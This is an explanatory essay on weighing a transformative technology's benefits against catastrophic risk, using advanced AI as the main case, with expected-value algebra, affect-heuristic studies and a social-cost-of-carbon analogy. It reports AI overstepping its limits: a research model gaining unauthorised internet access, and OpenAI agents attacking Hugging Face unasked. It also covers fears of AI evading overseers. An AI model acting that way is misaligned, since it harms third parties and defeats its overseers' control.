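# How to Weigh the Benefits of a Transformative Technology Against the Risk of Catastrophe

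## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Risk-benefit analysis compares the good an action may do with the harm it may do, to decide whether to take it. People apply it to drugs, dams and power stations, where even a bad outcome, such as patients falling ill or a valley flooding, is usually limited. A few technologies are harder to assess because critics think they could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example.

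In disputes over a transformative technology, one side often claims that a development path may end in catastrophe, and the other replies that the technology will bring benefits such as safer cars, better diagnosis and economic growth. A development path is a way of building and deploying a technology, including its pace, order of steps and safeguards. A person can therefore claim that one way of building AI may end in catastrophe without opposing AI itself.

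"Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong", an October 2019 article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quotes two well-known instances of the argument in order to reject them. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions often leave out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a public exchange with Elon Musk that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen made the case at length in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay for his venture capital firm a16z that called the development of AI a "moral obligation".

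The question became practical in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained internet access it should not have had, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic has delayed the first large stage of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The heads of both companies have called for limits, but President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

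### Comparing one course of action with another

Suppose a driver can pay $4 at a parking meter or take a 1-in-10 chance of a $50 fine. One tenth of $50 is $5, so not paying costs more on average, even though a driver who never pays avoids a fine on most days. The $5 is an expected cost. More generally, the expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An unlikely outcome can make up most of that sum if it is large enough. With a fine of $5,000 and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is still $5. Two people who disagree about the expected value of a technology may therefore disagree about how probable the outcomes are, how good or bad they are, or both, and it helps to find out which before going further.

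The driver was comparing two options, and with new technologies it is easy to overlook one of them. Suppose someone takes a herbal remedy for a cold and feels well a week later. The remedy deserves little of the credit, because most colds clear up in about that time without one. The baseline is what would happen, both good and bad, if people did not take the proposed action. If nobody builds advanced AI, people will go on dying of diseases that it might have cured, so the baseline includes those deaths as well as whatever dangers the world faces from other causes.

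It also matters whose action is under discussion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That sentence contains two baselines. In one, nobody builds advanced AI, and humanity forgoes the benefits and escapes the danger. In the other, a rival builds it, and much of the benefit and much of the danger arrive anyway, perhaps with worse safeguards. Either might follow if a careful company stopped. But an argument that counts both the full loss of the benefits and the rival's victory against stopping adds together losses from two different futures, only one of which can happen.

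Another mistake is to weigh a short delay against all the good that AI will ever do. Heating a house through a cold winter is worth a great deal, but turning the thermostat up from 21 to 22 degrees is worth much less, and a household doesn't decide whether to do so by recalling how unpleasant it would be to freeze. Economists call the worth of all the heating together its total benefit, and the worth of one more unit the marginal benefit. Anthropic's delay is a decision about marginal benefit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more. The public gives up whatever it would have gained from having the model that much sooner. This loss could be serious, since a treatment that arrives six weeks late comes too late for some patients, but it is smaller than the total benefit of AI.

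Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reason concerns Anthropic's loss from the delay. The public may lose less, since customers can turn to a competitor in the meantime. In other cases, the public loses more than the person making the decision. A man who burns wood in his stove gets the warmth, but his whole street gets the smoke. The smoke is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Externalities can also be welcome, as when a neighbour's front garden pleases passers-by. Someone who considers only his own gains and losses will tend to do too much that harms others and too little that benefits them.

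Both kinds of externality appear in the argument about AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic creates a good one, because other companies can copy the safety techniques it publishes and the cautious practices it shows to be commercially possible. He also concedes a bad one, that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this a poor exchange, because he considers the safety standard that Anthropic invites others to match still far too low. The two men agree about which effects exist but disagree about their size, and neither offers a measurement.

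### Risks that build up over time

Some dangers are best described by a hazard rate. For an old refrigerator that is still running, this is the chance per month that it breaks down, given that it has not broken down yet. Deaths and catastrophes also have hazard rates, and the condition that the event has not happened yet affects the calculation.

If a refrigerator's hazard rate is 1 percent a month, adding up twelve months gives a 12 percent chance of a breakdown within a year. This is slightly too high, because it counts the risk in later months even for refrigerators that have already failed. A more accurate calculation divides the year into a large number *n* of short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 − 0.12/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number raised to the power *n*. As the intervals shrink, the result approaches e^(−0.12), or about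 0.887, where e is the constant 2.718…. The chance of a breakdown within the year is therefore 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

Over one year the correction hardly matters. Over longer periods it does, and so does the accumulation itself. At the same 1 percent a month, the chance of a breakdown passes one half before the end of the sixth year and reaches about 70 percent after ten years, where plain addition would give an impossible 120 percent. When the rate changes along the way, one adds up the monthly rates first and then applies the same formula. Six months at 1 percent followed by six months at 0.2 percent sum to 0.072, and 1 − e^(−0.072) is about 7 percent. A repair halfway through the year thus removes more than a third of the year's risk. (The 1 percent is only a round number for practice. Nobody has measured a monthly hazard rate for an AI catastrophe.)

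A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. If a family lives in a house with faulty wiring, each month they stay there adds some chance of a fire. A step risk comes from making a particular change, however quickly or slowly people make it. Rewiring the house would end the state risk, but the electrician may get a shock or make a bad connection. Putting the job off from March to June adds three months of state risk, and it doesn't change the step risk unless somebody uses the time to find a better electrician.

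Advanced AI plausibly involves both state risks and step risks. Anthropic said it delayed mainly to improve the security around its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Theft is a state risk, since every month that a powerful model sits behind weak security gives thieves another month to try. Training a model more capable than any before it, and finding out only afterwards that it does not behave as intended, looks more like a step risk. Whether slowing down improves safety therefore depends on how a company uses the time. It may reduce both risks if it works on security and alignment, but if it only stops training and leaves its existing models badly guarded, the risk of theft keeps accumulating.

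### Three questions that people run together

The dispute about technology involves three separate questions: whether catastrophe is likely, whether the technology is worth the risk, and what should be done. People often answer one of them as though that settled the others. But a cyclist may think a serious crash unlikely and cycling well worth the risk, and still wear a helmet and keep off the main road.

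President Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown is partly about how likely a catastrophe is. He said that the dire warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were making claims about things that won't happen, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). His other reason, Garekar reports, is the contest with China. This reason is about what to do, and it assumes that China will pull ahead if America slows. It depends on the first reason more than it may seem to. If the warnings were correct, beating China to a catastrophe would be worth very little, and having a rival might be a reason to seek an agreement with it.

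Andreessen runs all three questions together. He insists that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will, so the idea that it might decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error". He also thinks the benefits are enormous, and he concludes that people have a "moral obligation" to build it. But if he is right about the danger, even modest benefits would be enough to outweigh a zero risk of extinction. A reader who doubts the toaster comparison will want to know how the benefits compare with a risk above zero, and calling AI development a moral obligation does not help the reader compare them.

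Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, more clearly separated AI's benefits from the likelihood of catastrophe. His letter to readers, *Existential Risk?*, responded to a public statement, signed by prominent AI scientists, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and he pointed to the lives it saves through better healthcare and safer cars. He did not treat these benefits as settling how likely extinction was, and said he felt obliged to keep an open mind and would talk to people who disagreed with him.

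Believing in the benefits doesn't commit anyone to speed either. In his September essay, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in the same essay he argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also propose limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. They warn, in a passage quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Even if all three men are mistaken about the facts, it is consistent to expect a technology to do great good and to want to build it more slowly.

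How likely a catastrophe is and what should be done about it are separate questions, but their answers depend on each other. Amodei recalls that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks as if building it were a roll of the dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He disagrees, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems and on what governments require of them. He seems right about this. Any estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe has to assume some path of development, and so it already assumes part of an answer to the question of what should be done.

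Amodei also claims that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". This forecast does not follow from the point about dice, since the probability of disaster could vary a good deal with people's choices and still be high even if they were as careful as possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the forecast more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers could make matters much worse, but doubts that competence and moderate caution are enough to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

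If the risk varies with the path, "is AI worth the risk?" is also too coarse a question, because it treats AI as a single thing to accept or refuse. The Business Times reported that Amodei wants the American government to be able to halt development temporarily, and wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. Trump has refused to slow down, but in December his officials met companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A temporary halt, a waiting period and an audit would each give up different benefits and reduce different risks, and someone who is sure that AI as a whole is worth having could still favour any of them.

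## What a list of benefits can and cannot show

Suppose a dockworker warns a family that the ferry to an island is overloaded and may sink, and the father answers that the island has lovely beaches. He may be right, but the beaches have no bearing on whether the ferry will sink. People who answer a warning about AI by mentioning safer cars and better diagnosis are often doing the same thing. The benefits still matter, because without them there would be no reason to take the risk.

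### Where benefits enter the argument

A warning about catastrophe, written out in full, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will follow a certain development path.
2. If they follow it, there is a probability *p* of catastrophe.
3. A catastrophe would be an enormous loss.

Therefore, developers should not follow that path as planned.

If AI would prevent many medical errors, developers may still follow the path, perhaps more eagerly. A catastrophe would be no less probable, and it would still be an enormous loss. So a person can believe everything on a list of benefits and also accept all three premises.

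The benefits matter when a critic argues from "*p* is above zero" to "stop." That conclusion does not follow automatically, because people accept a small chance of a terrible loss whenever they drive their children to school. The critic must also believe that the path's gains do not justify its risk, and nobody can judge that without counting the gains. On a charitable reading, this was Etzioni's point when he complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's potential benefits.

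A few benefits affect *p* itself. In his November essay, Amodei says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If he is right, those systems make a catastrophe less probable, unlike benefits such as safer cars.

A record of past technologies also differs from a list of future benefits. Andreessen claims in his essay for a16z that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, set off a moral panic. This is an argument about *p*, and it has some force, since a run of false alarms is a reason to be slower to believe the next one. But "technology" covers everything from hair clips to nerve gas, so a good record for most of it is weak evidence about any particular case. Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. A society's record also cannot include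 its own extinction, however dangerous its inventions were.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker also argued about *p*. He expected the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to eliminate the serious risks from AI, and thought it inappropriate to call attention to them. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it, so it is hardly a reason for them to keep quiet. Pinker may have been mistaken, but he was addressing the risk rather than listing benefits.

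### How much risk the benefits could justify

A little algebra shows how benefits and risk fit together. Let V0 be the value of not proceeding, V1 the value of proceeding and succeeding, and Vc the value of proceeding and ending in catastrophe. Each of these covers the whole future that follows, and not only what the technology adds to it. Success has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value of proceeding is

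(1 − *p*) × V1 + *p* × Vc,

which is the same as V1 − *p* × (V1 − Vc). Proceeding is the better choice when this is greater than V0, and rearranging gives

*p* < (V1 − V0) / (V1 − Vc).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is as good as staying put. The top of the fraction is how much better success would be than staying put, and the bottom is how much better success would be than catastrophe.

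Suppose that not proceeding is worth 100, a catastrophe leaves 0, and success is worth 150. The break-even risk is then 50/150, or about 33 percent. If further benefits raise the value of success to 300, the break-even risk rises to 200/300, or about 67 percent. The longer list doubles the highest risk worth taking, which can change the right decision. At a risk of 50 percent, proceeding has an expected value of 75 with the shorter list, so people should not proceed, and 150 with the longer list, so they should. But neither list shows whether the risk is 50 percent, and it could be 1 percent or 90 percent in either case.

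The formula also shows when an appeal to benefits works. With V0 and Vc as before, if a critic puts the risk at 10 percent, success has to be worth only a little more than 111 to justify proceeding, because 90 percent of 111 is about 100. This critic cannot rely on the size of the loss alone and must also argue that the benefits fall short of 111. If a critic puts the risk at 60 percent, success has to be worth more than 250. The same list of benefits might therefore be enough to answer one critic but not another, and the person offering it needs to ask how likely each critic thinks a catastrophe is.

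Putting a value on success is hard too. Twice as many benefits may not be worth twice as much, since extra wealth may matter less to people who are already rich. If a safer route would bring most of the same benefits, it is worth nearly as much as success. For example, if the value of the safer route (V0) were 140 and the value of success (V1) were 150, the break-even risk would be under 7 percent.

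The formula also implies that reducing the risk is worth more when success is worth more. If success is worth 150 and a catastrophe leaves nothing, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 1.5 to the expected value of proceeding. If success is worth 300, the same reduction adds 3. An enthusiast who doubles his estimate of what success is worth should therefore be willing to give up twice as much for the same reduction in risk, and it would be strange for him to cite the benefits as a reason to worry less about safety.

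### Russell's two replies

Russell calls the appeal to benefits "precisely backwards" for two reasons. One is that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have an incentive to develop it, so there would be no danger. This is a good answer to Zuckerberg's charge that critics of AI are arguing against safer cars, because critics who fear that people will find AI too useful not to develop already recognize its benefits.

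It doesn't help much with the weighing, however. Developers respond to the benefits they expect for themselves, which may be larger or smaller than the benefits to everyone else. And even when a real public benefit leads people into danger, it can still be large enough to justify that danger. For example, people climb ladders only because there is something to do at the top, and most of those climbs are worthwhile despite the risk of falling.

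His other reason is that if people do not successfully mitigate the risks, there will be no benefits. This is the more important reply because it turns a list of benefits into an argument for safety, but taken literally it is too strong. A developer who does nothing about a 20 percent risk of catastrophe still has an 80 percent chance of avoiding it and getting the benefits. And if AI cured a disease twenty years before it caused a catastrophe, the patients who recovered in those years would still have benefited.

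A catastrophe may also be partial. It might kill millions of people and leave the survivors with better medicine than they had before. Both partial survival and benefits enjoyed before the catastrophe raise Vc in the formula. If Vc is 50 instead of 0, and success is worth 150, the break-even risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. Russell's reply is closest to the truth when the catastrophe is early and complete, because hardly anyone has enjoyed the benefits by then and nobody is left to enjoy the rest.

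His example is nuclear power. He says accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely curtailed the industry's growth. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and by 2019 Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland had announced plans to do the same. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

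This supports a weaker claim than the one Russell makes. The accidents reduced the benefits of nuclear power, but many reactors went on producing electricity. The figures also don't separate the effect of the accidents from that of other changes in the same years, such as changes in construction costs. Amodei takes a different lesson from the same industry in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists nuclear power among the inventions that work well technically but have had much less impact because of "regulations or misplaced fears".

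The two explanations are compatible, since a real accident can also cause more fear than it deserves, but they imply different remedies. The industry needed better safety if the accidents were the main trouble, and a calmer public as well if the fear was out of proportion. But a developer who cared only about the benefits would still have had a reason to prevent the accidents, because they alarmed people whether or not the alarm was justified.

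### The same mistake in reverse

The argument for going ahead has its own premises: that developers can follow a certain path, that they will probably succeed, and that success would be worth far more than standing still. A list of dangers, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks, mass unemployment and machines that nobody can control, does not by itself refute these premises, just as a list of an antibiotic's side effects does not show that it will fail to cure an infection.

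The length of a list of dangers is also a poor guide to the total risk. Ten dangers that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening add up to a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, while a single danger could have a 1-in-5 chance.

The two mistakes differ somewhat. A person who argues from benefits has to assume that success is probable. A probable danger contradicts that assumption, but a benefit such as safer cars doesn't contradict the argument from risk. To use this difference, a critic has to show how probable the danger is rather than just name it.

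Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the risks of AI, and he shows how little the two lists conflict. His 2024 essay described a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought it could make major discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, come at least ten times faster, although experiments on living cells would still take time and clinical trials would still need patients. He hoped for comparable progress in mental health, poverty, government and the meaning people find in work.

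Amodei was describing V1 in the formula. He didn't estimate how likely it was, and he warned that everything he said could very easily be wrong. He said he usually talked about risks instead because he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, unless the risks derailed everything. People's actions, he thought, could greatly change how likely the risks were. If he is right, an hour spent on the risks does more good than an hour spent on the benefits, even for someone who cares mostly about the benefits.

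In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began it by returning to the benefits, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

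Two developments had convinced him to call for a slower pace. First, AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

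He had also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. In 2023 he thought the proposed pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Between the two essays he also raised his estimate of the danger, but he kept his high opinion of the benefits.

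Some readers distrust him for a different reason. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Andreessen's essay makes the opposite accusation, that some of the people who warn about AI are paid to do so. Such motives are a good reason to check a person's claims about benefits or risks, but they cannot show that either is unreal. Andreessen acknowledges that attacking motives is not enough.

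### Why lists persuade people anyway

People find a technology's benefits reassuring, even though benefits are weak evidence about the probability of catastrophe. Psychological research partly explains why. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier people judge a technology to be, the less beneficial they tend to think it is, and vice versa. This pattern was linked to how favorably people viewed the technology overall.

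In the real world, however, benefits and risks probably tend to rise together across the technologies still in use. A very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but one that is both useless and dangerous is unlikely to survive, because people would ban it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) made this argument in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general feeling that it is good or bad (their "affect"), a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

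In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Some took as long as they liked, and the others had about five seconds for each rating. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on their feelings. For each item, they calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, which runs from −1 (those who see more risk always see less benefit) through 0 (no relation) to 1. The average was −0.12 for the unhurried students and −0.37 for the hurried ones. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. When the researchers instead compared each student's ratings across the items, the difference between the groups was smaller and only borderline significant.

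The second experiment bears more directly on lists of benefits. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read only that the benefits were high, another only that the benefits were low, a third only that the risks were high, and the fourth only that the risks were low. (The paper reports 213 students in one place and 219 in another, and the four groups add up to 219.) The text on the high benefits of nuclear power, for instance, described its independence from oil imports and its almost unlimited supply but did not discuss accidents or waste.

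Students who read that the benefits were high lowered their average rating of the risk, for all three technologies. Reading about risk also changed their ratings of benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text did not address moved as the researchers predicted.

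The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time.

A much larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), gives more reason for confidence. It repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and technologies. Reading about high benefits lowered people's rating of the risk by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. Reading about high risks lowered their rating of the benefits by about 1 point, and reading about low risks raised it by about 0.7. But reading that the benefits were low did not make people think the risks were higher. Both exceptions in the original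 experiment also came from texts about low benefits.

Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues note that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". If so, someone who lowers a risk rating after reading about benefits may be reporting a better opinion of the technology as a whole rather than a belief that accidents are less likely. That would be a smaller mistake than misjudging the chance of an accident. The experiments also used familiar technologies, and a half-point shift in a rating for food preservatives doesn't show how far people would revise their estimate of an existential catastrophe.

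Still, the results suggest that readers could sensibly write down how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before reading *Machines of Loving Grace*. If their estimate has fallen by the end, they can look for the passage that gave them a reason to lower it. A better way of controlling AI might be such a reason, but a cure for cancer would not. Someone about to read a list of AI's dangers could do the same with their estimate of its benefits.

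## The comparison with industrial emissions and climate change

Coal, oil and gas made many societies rich. They heated houses, drove trains and ships, and helped make the fertilizer used to grow much of the world's food. Burning them also releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and is the main reason the world is now more than one degree Celsius warmer than in the late nineteenth century. The wealth these fuels produced is not evidence that burning them didn't cause this warming.

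The comparison is useful in disputes about AI because most people already accept both that industry has brought benefits, such as central heating, and that its emissions are warming the planet. Matthew Yglesias gives a simpler example in his newsletter Slow Boring: drug makers have become much better at producing fentanyl, and that progress has been bad.

Fossil fuels are a closer match for AI than fentanyl is, because the same process produces great good and great harm. An ordinary coal-fired power station cannot generate electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. Similarly, many people who fear advanced AI think the general ability that lets a system find a new drug might also let it evade its overseers.

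In both cases, the benefit also comes before the harm, and most of the harm falls on other people. A driver gets to work this morning, but much of the carbon dioxide from the trip stays in the air for centuries, adding to what earlier drivers emitted. It harms farmers who have never owned a car and children not yet born. An AI company earns revenue now, while a catastrophe would fall on billions of people who own no shares in it. The comparison is imperfect because an AI catastrophe might come soon enough to kill the developers too. That gives them a personal reason to be careful, which the driver lacks.

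### What one more ton costs

Economists compare the two sides using the social cost of carbon, the money value of all the damage that one more metric ton of carbon dioxide will do. The best-known recent estimates come from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put the damage at about $190 for a ton released in 2020 and $310 for a ton released in 2050. The later figure is higher because the world will be warmer and have more wealth to damage.

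The calculation starts with projections of population, income and emissions as far ahead as 2300. Because nobody knows what these will be, analysts use many possible futures instead of one. They use a climate model to calculate the temperature in each, then run it again with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide. The difference in temperature between the two runs is the warming that the pulse causes.

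Next they put a monetary value on the damage from that extra warming by estimating its effects on things like harvests, deaths, energy bills and coastal property. The EPA did this in three ways and averaged the results. One method used detailed local data, another estimated damage country by country, and a third pooled the findings of earlier studies.

The last step is discounting. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts give later benefits and harms less weight. If D₀ is the damage that an extra ton does in the year of its release, D₁ the damage a year later and so on, and r is the discount rate, then

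social cost of carbon = D₀ + D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …

Small differences in r matter a great deal over a century. At 2 percent, $100 of damage a hundred years from now counts as $13.80 today. At 3 percent it counts as $5.20, and at 7 percent as about 12 cents. EPA let its rates change over time with economic growth, but its estimate still depends heavily on the starting rate. The $190 assumes a starting rate of 2 percent. At 2.5 percent the same ton costs $120, and at 1.5 percent it costs $340.

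The official American figure has changed even more than that, as Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) recounts. The first Trump administration used values between $1 and $7. The Biden administration returned to the Obama administration's method, which gave $51, until EPA produced its own figure of $190. The first Trump administration had kept the Obama administration's climate models, but it tried to count only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of up to 7 percent. Two officials could therefore agree on how much warming to expect and still reach figures that differ by a factor of seven or more, because they disagreed about whose losses to count and how much weight to give later losses.

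The rise from $51 to $190 has a more mixed explanation. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objects that EPA more than tripled the estimated cost of a ton emitted in 2050 while cutting its projection of total emissions by over two thirds, and never broke down which changes caused the increase. The complaint about the missing breakdown is fair, but a higher cost per ton is compatible with lower total emissions. An extra ton warms the planet slightly more when the air contains less carbon dioxide, which offsets some of the reduction in damage that comes from a cooler world.

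Much of the increase comes from the discount rate. Rennert and colleagues, who built one of the three damage models that EPA used, calculated about $80 a ton at a rate of 3 percent and $185 at 2 percent. On their figures, the change in the rate matters more than all the new science combined. *Updated estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases*, published by Resources for the Future, the research institute that led that work, defends the lower rate on the grounds that market interest rates have fallen since officials calculated the old one in 2003. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, notes that EPA's $190 is close to Resources for the Future's $185. But EPA borrowed a damage model and the population and income projections from that project, so the agreement is only weak confirmation of either figure.

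The EPA also left out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, as well as the chance that some part of the climate passes a threshold and shifts abruptly. Leaving a harm out has the same effect as valuing it at zero, so the agency thinks its figure is probably too low.

Later academic estimates are further apart. In 2024 Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus used an updated version of Nordhaus's model and got about $66 for a ton emitted in 2020. Frances Moore and colleagues combined the published estimates with a survey of experts and got an average of $283. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig got more than $1,000 by studying how economies responded to swings in global temperature, whereas most earlier work used local temperature. It is hard to know whether economies would respond to lasting warming as they did to brief swings, so their figure is uncertain.

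Suppose that releasing one more ton is worth $50 to the person who does it, after paying for the fuel. By EPA's estimate, that ton does $190 of damage, so the world is $140 worse off. He will probably release it anyway, because he gets the $50 and other people bear nearly all of the $190.

This loss is compatible with fossil fuels having done far more good than harm. Imagine a village that burns enough coal to release ten tons of carbon dioxide. The most valuable ton keeps the clinic open and is worth $1,000, and the rest are worth $700, $500, $400, $300, $250, $200, $150, $100 and $50. Together they are worth $3,650 and do $1,900 of damage, so burning all the coal is $1,750 better than burning none. But each ton does $190 of damage, which is more than any of the last three is worth. If the villagers stop at seven, the net gain rises to $2,020.

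The clinic is a good argument against banning coal in that village, but not against a charge of $190 a ton, since the villagers would then keep the clinic open and give up only the last three tons. Likewise, AI's total benefits are a good argument against banning it, but not against most proposals to slow its development, which concern only how much more development to do at the margin.

### The American reversal

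The American government has since stopped doing this calculation. In January 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025) disbanded the working group behind the government's shared estimates and withdrew its figures. In a May memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, even when the courts require them to count the tons.

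Clark's reason was uncertainty about how fast economies will grow, what people will invent and which discount rate is right. He also listed doubt about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. He thought it misleading to compare estimates this uncertain with costs that agencies can measure well. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that under the new guidance "feelings, not facts" would guide policy.

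Clark's uncertainties are real, except for the doubt about human influence, which the temperature record does not support. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculations in effect values it at zero, which is one of the least plausible values. A federal appeals court told the Department of Transportation in 2008 that the value of reducing emissions "is certainly not zero". A rough estimate may also be good enough to make the decision. Emitting the ton that brings $50 of benefit does more harm than good if the damage is estimated at $51, $66, $190 or $1,000. Of these estimates, only the first Trump administration's $1 to $7 would make it worthwhile.

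Clark also told agencies to consider only harm within the United States unless the law requires more. If every country did this, they could all permit emissions that do more harm than good. Suppose each ton does $190 of damage, split equally among ten countries. Each country counts only its own $19 of harm, so it lets its citizens release tons that are worth $50 to them. Every country then suffers from the others' emissions, and each ton leaves the world $140 worse off.

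In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. This legal argument has no bearing on the effects of carbon dioxide. Health groups, states and cities have sued. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a court refused in October to suspend the repeal while the lawsuits proceed.

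EPA's analysis of the vehicle repeal shows how much the result depends on what analysts leave out. The agency claimed that the repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates instead that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost $700 billion or more. EPA counted no climate damage and no harm from dirtier air. It also counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings, on the theory that their dislike of fuel-saving technology cancels out the rest.

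EPA defended leaving out climate damage by saying that the repeal would change the global temperature very little compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The change is small, but so is the change from nearly any single policy. The same reasoning would therefore let regulators leave out the damage from nearly every policy, even though the combined damage could be large.

The reversals continued in September, when EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority* (2026) explains that the agency relied largely on cost and on whether plants could capture their carbon dioxide in time. Both belong in a risk-benefit analysis, since a rule that nobody can meet at a reasonable price may not be worth having. EPA's fact sheet (2026) estimates savings of up to $310 billion,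 but the analysis also has to count the harm from the added emissions. *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026) reports that in October the administration also decided to rescind the limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had prepared the $190 figure for the rule that set those limits.

### Epstein's case for fossil fuels

The Trump administration also defends fossil fuels by saying that they have saved millions of lives and lifted billions of people out of poverty. Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*, an opinion article, disputes that this has been true in the United States since 1980, citing the 36.8 million Americans who lived below the poverty line in 2023. This reply is weak because the 2023 figure does not show how many Americans would have been poor without cheap energy, and because most of the billions in the administration's claim live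 in other countries.

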